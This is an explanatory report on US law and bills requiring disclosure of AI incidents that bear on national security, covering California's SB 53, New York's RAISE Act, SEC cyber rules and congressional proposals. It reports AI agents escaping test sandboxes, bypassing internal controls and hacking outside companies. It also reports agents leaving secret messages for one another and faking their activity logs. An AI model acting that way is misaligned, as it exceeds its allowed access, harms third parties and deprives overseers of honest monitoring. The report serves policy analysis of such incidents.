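# Public disclosure of national-security AI incidents in US legislation

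## What is a duty to disclose an AI incident?

A duty to disclose an artificial intelligence (AI) incident is a company's legal obligation to tell someone outside the company when something goes wrong with an AI system it develops or runs. Airlines, hospitals and medical device makers in the United States already have such duties for serious accidents, but AI developers mostly do not. The Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad federal requirement that developers tell the public about dangerous model behavior or alarming new capabilities that have not yet caused concrete harm.

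The question became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, said that AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own) had bypassed its internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic, a rival developer, then reported that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, Rep. Lieu's office (2026) cited the continuing hacks as a reason to pass a law within the year.

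### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Broadly defined, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, nearly causes it or escapes control, or in which someone steals or tampers with the system. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, uses a narrower definition in *Name it to tame it*. It reserves "AI incident" for events that lead to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property or the environment, and calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an "AI hazard". Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count both harmful events and near misses as incidents, and note that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025.

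If a model copies itself to an outside server and an engineer deletes the copy an hour later, before it has done anything, the event is a hazard under the OECD's definitions. A law that covered only incidents in the OECD's sense would not cover it.

A near miss is an event that would have caused harm if not for luck or someone else's action. Near misses matter to safety engineers because they are so common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 percent did major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. Nobody knows whether AI incidents follow the hospital pattern, but if they do, a law that covers only actual harm would miss most of the incidents people could learn from.

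The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers near misses only when the sole reason harm did not occur was unrelated to the developer's safeguards, such as a third party's intervention or a user's lack of skill. The near-miss clause does not apply if the developer's own filter stops the attack.

Wei and Heim also separate safety incidents from security incidents. Safety measures protect people from the AI system, and security measures protect the AI system from people. The two kinds of incident often occur together, as when someone disables a model's safeguards and then uses the model to damage property. Engineers at other firms need to hear about a safety hazard to avoid it, but publicizing a security hole may help the next attacker. Much of the disagreement over publication arises because incidents bearing on national security tend to be of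 both kinds at once.

### What makes an incident a matter of national security

No sharp legal line exists here. The AI Incident Reporting Act refers to "the national security of the United States" again and again, but its list of definitions has no entry for the phrase. What the bill offers instead is a catalog of worrying events. Four kinds of event come up most often in this debate:

- Stolen weights: a foreign intelligence service copies an unreleased model from a developer's servers.
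- A model breaking into outside systems: OpenAI's agents compromise Hugging Face.
- Help with weapons: a chatbot supplies a small group with the steps it lacked for making a nerve agent.
- Failure in a military system: targeting software marks a hospital as an arms depot.

Only the break-in at Hugging Face happened. The other three examples are hypothetical, although Wei and Heim list cases in which general-purpose AI helped people plan attacks with explosives. The military example fits the proposed laws worst. The AI Incident Reporting Act has categories for theft of model weights, unauthorized access and help with weapons, but none for a failure on the battlefield. Such a failure would count only if it fell under another category or if the Secretary of Commerce added it by rule.

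### Weights, frontier models and loss of control

Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Whoever copies them can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor it or switch it off. A theft of weights can therefore count as a security incident before the thief uses them.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models, and lawmakers define the category in different ways. California's Senate Bill 53, a state law archived as *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, an online collection of AI legislation, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), another bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing at cloud prices. The *Secure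 Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, bases its definition on a model's ability to perform tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, including abilities it could gain through modification. The AI Incident Reporting Act leaves the thresholds to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have 180 days to write them.

A company can check a threshold of computing power before training starts, but a later model may become dangerous with less computing power. A capability test tracks the danger itself, but someone has to measure the capability, and the developer may not know whether the law applies until the model is finished. California's legislators saw the problem and told a state agency to review the definitions every year.

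Loss of control means that a model acts outside the limits its developer set and the developer cannot reliably stop it. Legal definitions vary considerably. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a "loss-of-control scenario" occurs whenever a covered system, outside structured testing, pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A model that altered its own safety restrictions without permission would qualify, even if an engineer fixed the problem within minutes. California's law counts loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury.

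### Agency, Congress, public

A law that requires a company to disclose an incident has to specify who must be told. It can require disclosure to a government agency, Congress or the public, with a different amount of detail for each. Discussions of AI policy often don't distinguish between these audiences, because "reporting", "disclosure" and "transparency" can refer to informing any of them.

Under California's law, a report can be mandatory and still secret. Suppose a developer discovers on March 3 that it has lost control of a frontier model and that someone has died as a result. It must report this to the state's Office of Emergency Services by March 18, fifteen days later. (If the incident still threatened lives, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.) A journalist who then asks for the report has no right to it, because the law exempts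 such reports from California's public records act. From January 2027, the office must produce a yearly summary for the legislature and the governor, with the incidents anonymized and aggregated. Even if the developer complies fully, the public may learn only that some incidents occurred.

Two federal bills, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, also exempt what companies submit from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request records from a federal agency. Both bills invoke FOIA's exemption for records that another statute requires an agency to withhold. Neither bill requires or forbids a company to announce an incident itself.

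Disclosure to Congress falls between disclosure to an agency and disclosure to the public. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Secretary of Commerce to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of a report that describes an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. Members of Congress can ask questions and hold hearings, so an incident reported to them is more likely to become public, though this is not guaranteed.

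Other proposals would do the reverse, letting the public read about incidents that nobody had to report. The Senate's Secure A.I. Development Act would create a public database of AI incidents, drawn from press accounts and from reports that companies, researchers and others choose to submit, with the names of those affected removed unless they consent. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, would likewise set up a voluntary program and a national database. Two years earlier, *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a similar voluntary federal hub that would show the public some of the data, often in less detail than the government saw.

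Most bills that people call "incident reporting" bills, then, do not require anyone to publish an account of a particular incident.

### The four choices in every reporting law

A law that requires companies to disclose AI incidents must specify what counts as an incident, how fast the company must report it, who reads the report and what happens if the company fails to file one. Wei and Heim divide the subject into seven dimensions, including the purpose of the reporting system and the anonymity of those who report. The four questions above are enough for comparing bills, and the sixteen-page AI Incident Reporting Act illustrates all of them.

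Its list of reportable activity has seven entries, ranging from signs that a model is evading human oversight, through theft of weights and dangerous capabilities, to a catch-all that the Secretary can fill in later. The exact wording of such lists matters. Wei and Heim describe state data-breach laws that made an exception for encrypted data, so companies did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1 percent fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

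The bill gives a developer seven days to report, starting when the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that a reportable event has occurred. This starting point, or trigger, can matter as much as the number of days. A company that has good reason to suspect a theft on Monday but confirms it three weeks later would already be late under this bill, whereas if the trigger were confirmation, the seven days would only just be starting. To make the deadline easier to meet, the bill lets companies file what they know and add the rest in later reports.

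The report goes to the Secretary of Commerce, who may pass it to other agencies, including the intelligence services and law enforcement. Who receives a report affects what people are willing to disclose. Wei and Heim point to aviation, where airline staff send confidential accounts of near misses to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and so cannot punish them. That system has received more than two million reports. A railroad system modeled on it, also under NASA, attracted 23 of about 800 companies, so a recipient that cannot punish companies is evidently not enough to get them to take part.

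A developer that breaks the rules would face a civil penalty of up to $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate offense. The bill bars the use of a report as evidence against the company that filed it, although a court could still hold the company liable on evidence obtained independently. This combination makes sense given Wei and Heim's observation that systems rarely aim both to learn from accidents and to penalize those responsible, because fear of punishment discourages candor. The bill also keeps reports from the public, which keeping them out of court does not in itself require.

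A bill can give enforcement to an agency other than the Commerce Department. The AI Kill Switch Act would give it to the Department of Homeland Security, and a transparency bill from four senators would give it to the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

### How a bill becomes law

Many proposals begin as discussion drafts, which members of Congress circulate for comment and which have no official standing. A proposal formally becomes a bill when a member introduces it in the House of Representatives, where its number begins with "H.R.", or in the Senate, where its number begins with "S." The chamber then refers the bill to a committee, and most bills go no further. The committee may hold hearings, amend the text and vote to send it to the full chamber, whose leaders decide whether it gets a vote.

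The Senate can pass an uncontroversial bill at once by unanimous consent, but a single senator can block this by objecting. The bill can still pass after an objection, but it must compete for limited floor time, and opponents can usually force its supporters to find 60 votes out of 100. Once one chamber has passed a bill, the other must pass the same text. The president can then sign or veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Sponsors of small bills often avoid much of this process by attaching them to a large bill that Congress is sure to pass, such as the annual defense bill.

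Bills lapse if they have not passed both chambers by the end of a two-year Congress. A sponsor who wants to continue must reintroduce the bill under a new number and restart the process. An earlier bill on AI incidents, which would only have had a federal agency study the need for voluntary reporting, seems to have lapsed this way. Open States' legislative tracking record, *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024), shows that sponsors introduced the bill on September 20, 2024, and that a House committee approved it by voice vote five days later. The record lists no further action, and that Congress ended in January 2025. The present Congress, the 119th, ends on January 3, 2027.

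## What must companies already disclose under the law in force?

A developer that finds alarming behavior in a model during testing may have no clear duty to tell the public. In September 2026 Merken and Scarcella named four circumstances that could create such a duty: a data breach, an effect on investors, harm to consumers, or an industry-specific reporting rule. Legislators and regulators wrote nearly all of these rules for problems other than AI. Whether the public hears about a dangerous model therefore depends largely on whether the danger resembles an older problem, such as the theft of a customer list.

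The gap is widest for new capabilities. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra, an unreleased model, had crossed a critical safety threshold and might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. The company paused some internal work on the model while it strengthened its security, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI could have kept quiet without breaking any general federal disclosure rule, because a new capability is neither a data breach nor a consumer injury.

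### The SEC's four-day rule

The federal rule closest to a duty of prompt public disclosure exists to protect investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, requires public companies to disclose serious cybersecurity incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for major news between regular financial reports. The requirement took effect for all but smaller companies on December 18, 2023, according to National Law Review's *SEC Cyber 8-K Rules Effective Today*, and was still in force in September 2026. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the company's finances and operations. The SEC posts the filing online for anyone to read.

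An event belongs on the form only if it is a material cybersecurity incident. The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorized occurrence on or through the company's own information systems that endangers those systems or the information in them. An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

Whether a public company must disclose an incident under this rule depends mostly on whether the incident is material to its shareholders. Danger to the nation counts only to the extent that it also threatens the company's value. The theft of a flagship model's weights would probably be material, because the weights are among the most valuable things the company owns. But if an agent escaped its test environment for an afternoon and broke into a small firm's server, the incident could alarm security engineers across the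 country and still matter little to shareholders.

The four business days start when the company decides that the incident is material. Suppose a developer learns on Monday, March 2 that someone has copied its weights, investigates for two weeks, and concludes on Monday, March 16 that the theft is material. It must file by Friday, March 20, eighteen days after it learned of the copying. The company must decide "without unreasonable delay", but the rule sets no specific deadline for that decision. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from a vendor of filings data, warns that the dates of discovery, decision and filing can be weeks apart.

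In May 2024 the director of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance also urged companies to use Item 1.05 only for material incidents, according to Loeb & Loeb's *SEC Director of Corporate Finance Issues Guidance on Disclosure of Cybersecurity*. Companies can voluntarily disclose other incidents elsewhere on the form.

Only companies that report to the SEC have to file under Item 1.05. Among the big AI developers, these include Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI was private when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the rule did not apply to it. A private developer comes under the rule when it registers its securities, usually to sell shares to the public.

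Even then, much would go unreported. Meta disclosed a breakout similar to OpenAI's a few days later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Being a public company did not by itself oblige Meta to file a Form 8-K about it, because an intrusion by a test agent would have to do a great deal of damage to matter to the shareholders of a company that size.

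### When the Attorney General can postpone the news

A company may delay its Item 1.05 filing if the U.S. Attorney General tells the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days. The Attorney General can extend it by up to 30 more days and, in extraordinary circumstances, by up to a final 60. The final extension is available only for risks to national security. Any delay beyond those 120 days requires an SEC order.

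Companies send their requests through the FBI. Under the guidelines of the Department of Justice (2023), the Attorney General must act within the same four business days that the company has to file. SEC staff have made clear that if the Attorney General refuses or has not answered by the deadline, the company must still file. Skadden's *FBI, DOJ and SEC Publish Guidance* (2023) therefore advises companies to take the facts to the FBI early, even before they have determined whether the incident is material.

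Whether a company may delay disclosure depends on the harm that publication would do, not on how bad the incident was. The Justice Department wants companies to explain how disclosing on schedule could harm national security or public safety. One ground it accepts for delay is that the attackers used a technique with no well-known remedy, so an announcement might lead others to copy it.

Applied to AI, this test would treat similar-looking cases differently. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights, the theft would be very serious, but the thieves would already know what they took, and it is hard to see how a bare announcement would help them. The argument for delaying disclosure would be much stronger if they got in through a flaw that other developers share and have not yet fixed.

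Companies have rarely used the delay, but two have described it in their filings. AT&T learned on April 19, 2024 that a hacker claimed to have copied its call logs. The Justice Department approved a delay on May 9 and another on June 5, and AT&T filed on July 12, 84 days after it learned of the claim. The stolen records covered calls and texts of nearly all its wireless customers over several months of 2022.

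The second company, F5, makes networking and security products that many large organizations run. It discovered on August 9, 2025 that hackers working for a foreign state had been inside its systems for a long time. They had copied some of its source code and information about flaws it had not yet announced. The Justice Department approved a delay on September 12, and F5 filed on October 15, 67 days after discovering the breach.

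F5's case is probably the closest recorded parallel to a theft of model weights from a public company, because state hackers copied the core of a valuable product and early disclosure of the unfixed flaws could have put customers at risk. Both filings also gave the dates when the Justice Department intervened, so readers could later work out how long the government had helped delay disclosure.

### Reports that only the government reads

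The other federal incident rules that might apply to an AI developer require reports to an agency. The broadest is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), which requires operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The reports go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyberdefense agency, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026).

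These duties do not yet bind anyone, because they depend on a final rule that CISA has not issued. A lapse in its parent department's funding delayed the agency's meetings with industry until June 2026, and it then aimed to finish the rule in September. Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026) reports that CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on October 1. The review was still under way on November 10, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). In the meantime, CISA has added questions about attackers' techniques to its existing incident reporting form.

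Nobody outside the government yet knows which AI developers the final rule will cover. Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) says the rule would cover a wide range of owners and operators in 16 sectors of the economy. Information technology is one of those sectors, so the rule may well cover large AI developers. Poireault's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026) found that key details remained uncertain in late September.

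CIRCIA would in any case do little to inform the public about AI. Congress exempted the reports from FOIA and restricted regulators' use of them against the companies that file them. The duty to report falls on the organization that experiences the incident. When one company's model attacks another company, the obvious party to report is the victim, who may not know that the attacker was a model under test. Hugging Face, for example, detected and stopped its intruder days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own evaluation.

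An older 72-hour rule applies to defense contractors. Under the Defense Department's standard contract terms, a company that holds sensitive but unclassified defense information must report a cyber incident affecting that information, or the systems that hold it, to the department within 72 hours of discovery. The department protects the contractor's identity and proprietary details. An AI developer with a military contract can come under this rule, but only for intrusions. If targeting software marks a hospital as an arms depot, as in the hypothetical case above, the contractor has no cyber incident to report because nobody has broken into anything.

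### False safety claims and stolen personal data

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. Merken and Scarcella suggest that this could include a developer that conceals known security weaknesses or advertises safeguards that turn out not to work. The FTC's authority gives companies a reason to avoid misleading the public, but it sets no deadline for disclosing an incident. The agency can also more easily pursue a developer that promises its test agents cannot reach the internet, and then hides the fact that they have, than one that made no such promise.

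The Justice Department might also prosecute. Merken and Scarcella describe a theory under which prosecutors would use existing fraud, securities or computer-crime statutes against a company that recklessly or knowingly let its system commit a crime. A trial would make facts public, but only years later and only if prosecutors brought a case.

Data-breach laws produce prompt notices. All 50 states require companies to tell people when a security breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, and some also require notice to a regulator. Federal statutes add similar duties in health care and finance. These laws would apply to an AI company as they would to a retailer, but they concern the exposed data rather than the intruder. In July 2026 it was still unclear whether OpenAI's agents had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models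 Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. If they had taken personal information, affected users might have received a letter about it, but the letter would not have had to explain how a model escaped from a test at another company.

### California's SB 53

California was the first state to write an incident-reporting law specifically for frontier AI. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above a threshold of 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

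SB 53 requires all frontier developers to report incidents, but its penalties apply only to large ones. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted two publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was known to be large. On that count, xAI had to report incidents but faced no fine under SB 53 for failing to do so. Companies do not always publish how much computing power they use, so there may have been other frontier developers.

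The law calls a reportable event a "critical safety incident". There are four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

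A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

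Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require that harm has already happened. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft unless someone was hurt as a result. If a chatbot gave a terrorist group the missing steps for making a nerve agent, the developer would have to report it only after an attack. The fourth kind covers near misses, but only those involving deception by the model.

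The act's chapter on whistleblowers uses a slightly wider definition, under which a theft of weights also counts if it leads to property damage. That definition only helps to decide which employees the chapter protects and does not affect what the company must report.

The requirement of prior harm also weakens the emergency deadline. It drops from the usual 15 days to 24 hours when lives are at risk, but only if the event is already a critical safety incident. If a model has escaped and seems about to hurt someone for the first time, this provision does not require the developer to call the police unless the model's conduct meets every part of the deception test.

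The state law has two exceptions for the federal government. Risks from lawful federal activity do not count as catastrophic risks, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. Some exception of this kind was probably unavoidable, because a state has little power to regulate the Pentagon. But the exceptions make the law weakest for models used in military and intelligence work, where incidents are especially likely to involve national security.

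A report to the state can be very short. It must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Developers file it with the Governor's Office of Emergency Services through a confidential portal, which the public can also use, according to the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office may share reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government.

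The legislature explained in the act that it kept these reports from the public because publishing details from them might endanger people or hinder the response to the incident. The same act opens with a finding that mandatory reporting is necessary to give "the government and the public" timely and accurate information, but only the government receives that information for individual incidents.

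Each large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, including how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments. The developer may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. It sends the state summaries of its assessments of models it uses only internally, usually every three months, and these stay confidential.

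These published frameworks have some legal force. The state Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. A company that promised in its framework to announce every serious escape could be fined for hiding one. But no company has to make that promise, and one that did could later amend its framework and publish its reasons within 30 days. The fine is also small for companies of this size, since $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue even for a developer that only just qualifies as large.

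SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The act protects employees who work on critical safety incidents from retaliation if they take serious concerns to the Attorney General or a federal authority, but does not give them the same protection if they go to a newspaper.

### New York's RAISE Act

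New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. In her signing memorandum, she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). An amendment in March 2026 brought the act close to California's law.

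One amendment to New York's RAISE Act defines large developers by revenue instead of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The negotiations also removed third-party audits and whistleblower protections and lowered the fines, but kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. California gives developers 15 days to file such a report.

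Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and large developers will pay for it through assessments. Only the state, not private citizens, can sue over a missed report, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, which also describes the penalties.

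| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Reportable event | Critical safety incident, four kinds | The same four kinds |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from identifying the incident |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
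| What the public can read | Safety frameworks and transparency reports | Safety frameworks and transparency reports |

Outsiders often modify a model after its release, and the original developer may know little about what they did. Under Hochul's agreement with the legislature, the developer may describe the limits of its knowledge in its report in such cases, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

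Illinois has enacted a third law, SB 315, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two. According to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), all three states define a critical safety incident identically. This is convenient for large developers, but it also means that an incident not covered by one state's definition is not covered by the others.

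In both California and New York, the state office may designate a federal reporting standard as a substitute for the state's own. Davis Polk counts this among the New York office's main powers. In California, the federal standard must be substantially equivalent or stricter, but it need not require any report to the state. A federal law could also override the state laws outright, a possibility the current Congress is considering.

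### How the state laws have worked so far

The break-in at Hugging Face was the first serious test of SB 53, but the law did not require a report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10, 2026 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for one, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The public learned of the attack because first Hugging Face and then OpenAI chose to announce it. OpenAI also told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, which SB 53 had not required.

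Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth kind of incident, deception, could apply. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behavior itself, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill. KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running therefore overstates the exclusion. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the incident arguably meets this part of the definition.

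When they wrote in July, they could not tell whether the agents had deceived anyone, because public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Evidence came in late August from an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, Mission Local reports. Tampering with logs looks very much like deception aimed at a developer's monitoring.

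The remaining requirement is that the event demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to satisfy. A break-in with limited financial damage is far less serious than 50 deaths, though it seems at least reasonable to argue that agents able to escape, coordinate and conceal their tracks have made a later disaster more likely. But the developer applies the test first, and it has a strong incentive to read ambiguous words in its own favor. Arnold and Llerena object to the whole arrangement, arguing that nobody can judge such risks without the information a report is supposed to supply.

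State officials have defended the narrow scope. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable for an ordinary theft of payroll data, which does not concern a frontier-safety office, but it is a weaker defense in a case where the models themselves did the hacking. SB 53 also failed to cover the unauthorized access that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed, and a May incident in which agents linked to OpenAI hijacked a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed the May incident, and the public learned of it from Reuters.

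It is unclear whether any developer has filed a critical safety incident report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Because the reports are confidential, it is hard for the public to tell whether a company has filed any. The main enforcement step so far is an investigation into the OpenAI hack, announced by state Attorney General Rob Bonta. It has not led to any reported penalty under SB 53.

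The episode led OpenAI's leaders to call for California to strengthen SB 53. They had opposed SB 1047, a stricter state bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack.

On November 10, 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argued that SB 53 was a critical first step but that California still needed to ensure the government received enough information about serious incidents. Eight days later, Governor Newsom's administration published recommendations to expand incident reporting and to let the state order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) cites dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside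 platforms.

These are proposals, and the existing definition stands until the legislature changes it. If the state's first annual summary, due in 2027, reports no incidents, readers will not be able to tell whether developers ignored the law or had no incidents that met its definition.

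## Which bills are before Congress, and how far have they got?

Congress has not enacted any law that requires AI developers in general to report incidents to the government or the public. About a dozen bills and drafts that touch on the subject were in circulation by December 8, 2026, nearly all from June or later. Neither chamber had passed one, and most had got no further than introduction.

### Two early bills

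On May 1, 2024, Senators Mark Warner (D-Va.), who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, and Thom Tillis (R-N.C.) introduced the earliest of these proposals, the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have created a public database of AI security and safety incidents, including near misses, to which companies could voluntarily report. It would also have adapted the government's catalogs of software flaws to AI and set up a center at the National Security Agency to study attacks on AI systems.

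The bill's announcement, *Warner, Tillis Introduce Legislation to Advance Security of Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2024), includes endorsements from IBM, the Center for AI Policy (an advocacy group) and a technology trade association. Such broad support is easier to win for a voluntary scheme. Despite this support, the bill lapsed without passing when that Congress ended in January 2025.

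Senators Josh Hawley (R-Mo.) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Conn.) introduced a much more forceful bill in 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938). It would require developers of the largest models to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing, and would ban the release of any model whose developer refused. Developers would have to hand over their code, training data and model weights on request. The department would also have to draw up options for nationalization in case testing suggests that superintelligence is approaching.

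S. 2938 mainly concerns testing AI models rather than reporting incidents. The department's tests would estimate how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident", such as a loss of control. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill provides for yearly updates to Congress but no standing system for reporting incidents that have already happened. The same article quotes Daniel Ho of Stanford, who urged lawmakers to combine testing with adverse-event reporting so that the government and the public could learn as the technology changed.

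The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face supports Ho's argument. One of the OpenAI models involved had not been released, and the attack took place during OpenAI's internal evaluation. A government test that a model must pass before release could easily have come too late.

### June and July 2026

The busiest period began on June 4, 2026, when Reps. Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.) and Lori Trahan (D-Mass.) published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, a national framework that would also have blocked certain state AI laws for three years. A safety group immediately criticized the draft, saying it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the draft would also have extended through fiscal 2035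 the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to share information about cyber threats.

Three weeks later, Rep. Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, H.R. 9477. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* dates the introduction to June 25. Moran's bill is much narrower than the Obernolte-Trahan draft. It is meant to get information to the Secretary of Commerce, and contains no licensing system, no compulsory outside audits and no power to shut a model down. In a statement archived by Capitol Releases, Moran justified the bill by saying that the country has had "no clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong".

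The U.S. House of Representatives text has a drafting stamp of June 23, about a month before OpenAI's announcement, so Moran was not reacting to the OpenAI breach. Another episode that June illustrates his complaint better. The Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The department lifted the controls later that month. No federal rule had required anyone to report the flaw to the government.

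Warner introduced the Secure A.I. Development Act, S. 5061, on July 21. Its official purpose, "to improve the tracking and processing of security and safety incidents", repeats the wording of his and Tillis's bill from two years earlier, and the new bill keeps the voluntary public database. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026), lists no co-sponsors and no action after introduction.

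Two more House bills followed on July 23, days after OpenAI's disclosure. One was the AI Kill Switch Act, from Rep. Ted Lieu (D-Calif.) with Moran as co-sponsor. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the bill would also require companies to report incidents. CISA, the civilian cyberdefense agency, would write the rules on which companies, models and incidents the law covers.

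Two advocacy groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the Kill Switch Act. The House did not go on to hold a floor vote, although an article reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu as *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026) described it as "set to consider" the bill. That description was accurate only in the sense that it applies to every new bill.

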